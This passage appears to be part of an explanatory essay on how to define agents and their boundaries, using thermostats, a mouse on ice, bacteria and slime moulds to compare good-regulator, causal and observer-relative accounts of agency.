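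They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's own state changes in response. An observer then chooses a *good set*, G, which contains the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of combined states, R, that

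- contains at least one state
- has no way out, so a system that is in R at one step is still in R at the next
- lies entirely inside G.

A system that starts in R therefore succeeds for ever.

We can work this out for a much simplified thermostat. At each step, the air warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The heater is then on if the air is below 20 °C and off otherwise. Suppose temperatures from 18 to 22 °C count as good. If the air is at 19 °C with the heater on, it warms to 20 °C and the heater switches off. The air then cools to 19 °C, the heater switches on, and the cycle repeats. The two combined states in this cycle, 19 °C with the heater on and 20 °C with it off, meet all three conditions for R.

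To find out what the thermostat "believes", we take each of its states and list the states of the environment that go with it in R:

ψ(x) = every y for which (x, y) is in R

Here x is the agent's state, y is the environment's state, and ψ(x) is the agent's belief. The thermostat believes that the air is at 19 °C when the heater is on and at 20 °C when the heater is off. Its goals come from G in the same way, so in either state it wants the air to be between 18 and 22 °C.

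Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading they still include every state of the environment that remains possible. Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met.

The beliefs depend on which R we choose, and there is often more than one. In the example, both of these work:

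| Choice of R | Belief when the heater is on | Belief when the heater is off |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest | The air is at 19 °C | The air is at 20 °C |
| The largest | The air is between 18 and 21 °C | The air is between 19 and 22 °C |

Nothing in the thermostat decides between them.

By this definition, a doorstop is also a good regulator. It has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that all is well and will stay that way. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. Our thermostat's model is slightly less trivial than the doorstop's, because the thermostat's belief changes when the heater switches on. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a way to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest.

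The theorem makes regulation look like a poor mark of agency. Requiring a model doesn't exclude any regulators, since every regulator has one in this sense. Everything also counts as a regulator if we put every possible state in the good set. And the definition treats agent and environment almost alike, so we could again call the room the agent.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that an observer has to choose which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They also suggest ways to do without the observer. One is to study every possible boundary and goal at once. Another is to define the good set as only those states in which the system still exists, which would bring back self-maintenance.

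### The rock in the pipe

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. They imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and water would run past it, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would have picked a bigger rock.

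Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25 per cent of the time. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the ice became so bad that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, its chance of getting the cheese by setting off to the right would fall to 0.3, and it would do better to set off to the left. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches direction passes the test. In a further experiment, where its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

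To test the thermostat, we can replace the heater with a machine that cools. When the air gets cold, the strip bends and switches the machine on, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat alone fails the test because it doesn't adapt to the change. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass without its designer, because it found new settings after he reversed a connection.

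The test separates systems that adapt from systems that merely succeed, which feedback alone couldn't do. But the boundaries it gives are odd. The agent that keeps the room warm includes the engineers who designed the thermostat, even if they died decades ago. The test also assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same goal, so it counts a person and a helpful robot as one agent if they want exactly the same outcome. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it.

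The test also takes its variables as given. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If we include all three, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the goal if we leave out the readings. Each answer is sensible, but they differ only because of which variables we included.

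The test also requires that someone can change the rule behind each variable, such as how slippery the ice is. A reader of the online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, objected that if nobody can change such a rule, or observe it except through its effects, the modeller has imagined it.

A simpler experiment shows that a heating system's target can be shifted through the lever or the sensor but not through the heater. In the room whose heater gives more heat the colder the air is, the air settles at 18 °C on a freezing day with the lever at 20. Moving the lever to 22 raises this to 19.8 °C, and so does leaving it at 20 and making the sensor read 2 degrees too low. With the lever at 20 and the sensor accurate, doubling the heater's strength raises the air only to 18.9 °C, and no heater, however strong, will take it past 20.

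*The ground of optimization* describes a regulator and what it acts on as one system. This experiment gives us a reason to distinguish the parts of that system, because it shows a difference between them that anyone can check. But it doesn't settle whether the room regulates the heater, because the weather would then play the role that the dial plays when we say the heater regulates the room.

### The system's own variables

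The observer's choices would matter less if the system's own processes already determined some of the relevant variables. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) separates the variables an observer uses to describe a system from those the system itself uses. A cell could contain a vast number of different molecules, but its signalling reactions respond to only some of the differences between them. Horibe and Suzuki call this *internal coarse-graining*. The few resulting quantities then restrict what the molecules do next. They call this *downward causation*, but they don't mean that it involves a new physical force.

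The bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because a rise usually means that oxygen is about to run out. Under conditions that reversed this link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Temperature therefore belongs in a description of *E. coli* because of how the bacterium works, whether or not it interests the observer.

Horibe and Suzuki apply their account to several systems. A rolling stone has no variables of its own. In the Watt governor, the angle of the arms controls the steam, but they say this happens by direct physical contact, without any compression of information. A Braitenberg vehicle, a simple robot whose sensors drive its motors, can look lifelike, but they think its purpose exists only in the observer's description. They classify a bacterium as a minimal agent.

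Their verdict on the governor is doubtful. The angle of its arms reflects the engine's overall speed and not the motion of each part, which looks like compression. So does the response of a thermostat's strip to the combined effect of billions of air molecules. The clearer difference again depends largely on self-maintenance: a bacterium's organisation serves to keep the bacterium going, while engineers designed the governor to meet a goal of theirs.

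In practice, a description can also fit perfectly without showing which variables are the cell's own, because the chemical network that steers *E. coli* towards food is mathematically equivalent to the best strategy an observer could write down. Horibe and Suzuki propose changing the conditions to see whether the system reorganises itself in a way that no fixed description predicts. This resembles the test that the rock failed. In the temperature example, though, a population, not a single cell, reorganised itself over generations. Horibe and Suzuki also admit that their measures still evaluate the system from outside.

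A similar proposal, *the mechanistic and normative structure of agency*, counts agents as real relative to a perspective, but requires the perspective to be the system's own. A dog would then be an agent regardless of what we wanted to know about it. We would still need a way to tell which systems have a perspective.

### One boundary, several, or whichever we need

These arguments don't settle whether each agent has one true boundary, several real ones, or a boundary that depends on our purpose. We would expect different evidence under each view.

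If there is one true boundary, methods that rely on different assumptions should agree about where it is, even as we add detail to our models. Moving a dog and tracing which of its parts maintain one another give nearly the same boundary, with disputes about its gut bacteria and winter jacket. For the heated room, the methods disagree, because moving the equipment leaves the air out of the regulator, while measuring integrated information includes it.

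If there are several real boundaries, we should find systems that share parts but succeed and fail separately, no matter who observes them. Living bodies provide good evidence of this. The cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour have long outlived her, and the loops that regulate an athlete's blood pressure and temperature work against each other after exercise.

If the boundary depends on our purpose, the best place to draw it should change with the question even when nothing in the system has changed. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues for a view of this kind from the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist might describe the amount of living matter, ρ, in each segment of its network of tubes with

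dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term pulls segment i towards its set point, ρᵢ*, and the second is the flow from the neighbouring segments, j. The constants α and β set the strength of each term. This description treats the mould as a very simple agent. A developmental biologist might see many small regions that each pursue goals and together pursue a larger one. A computer scientist might see an algorithm and no agent, and a cognitive scientist might deny that there is an agent because the mould has no memory or idea of a goal. Hallgren concludes that none of these views is simply wrong, because each is useful for different predictions.

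This shows that scientists choose models to suit their work, but it doesn't show that their whole disagreement is about purposes. By Hallgren's own account, the cognitive scientist expects the mould to learn nothing in one maze that helps it in another, and an experiment could prove that wrong. The control theorist's equation also wouldn't show that the set points belong to the mould, because the equation's first term has the same form as the equation for a cooling cup of tea.

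Better evidence that the boundary is the observer's choice would be two descriptions that agree about the result of every possible experiment and differ only in convenience. For example, we can describe the regulator as the strip and heater, with or without the air. People who disagree about whether the air is part of the regulator still agree about what would happen if someone pumped it out. A builder listing what to put in the van has no reason to include the air, but an engineer working out how quickly the room will warm up does. Either of them can still draw the boundary wrongly, because a builder who leaves out the heater won't be able to warm the house.
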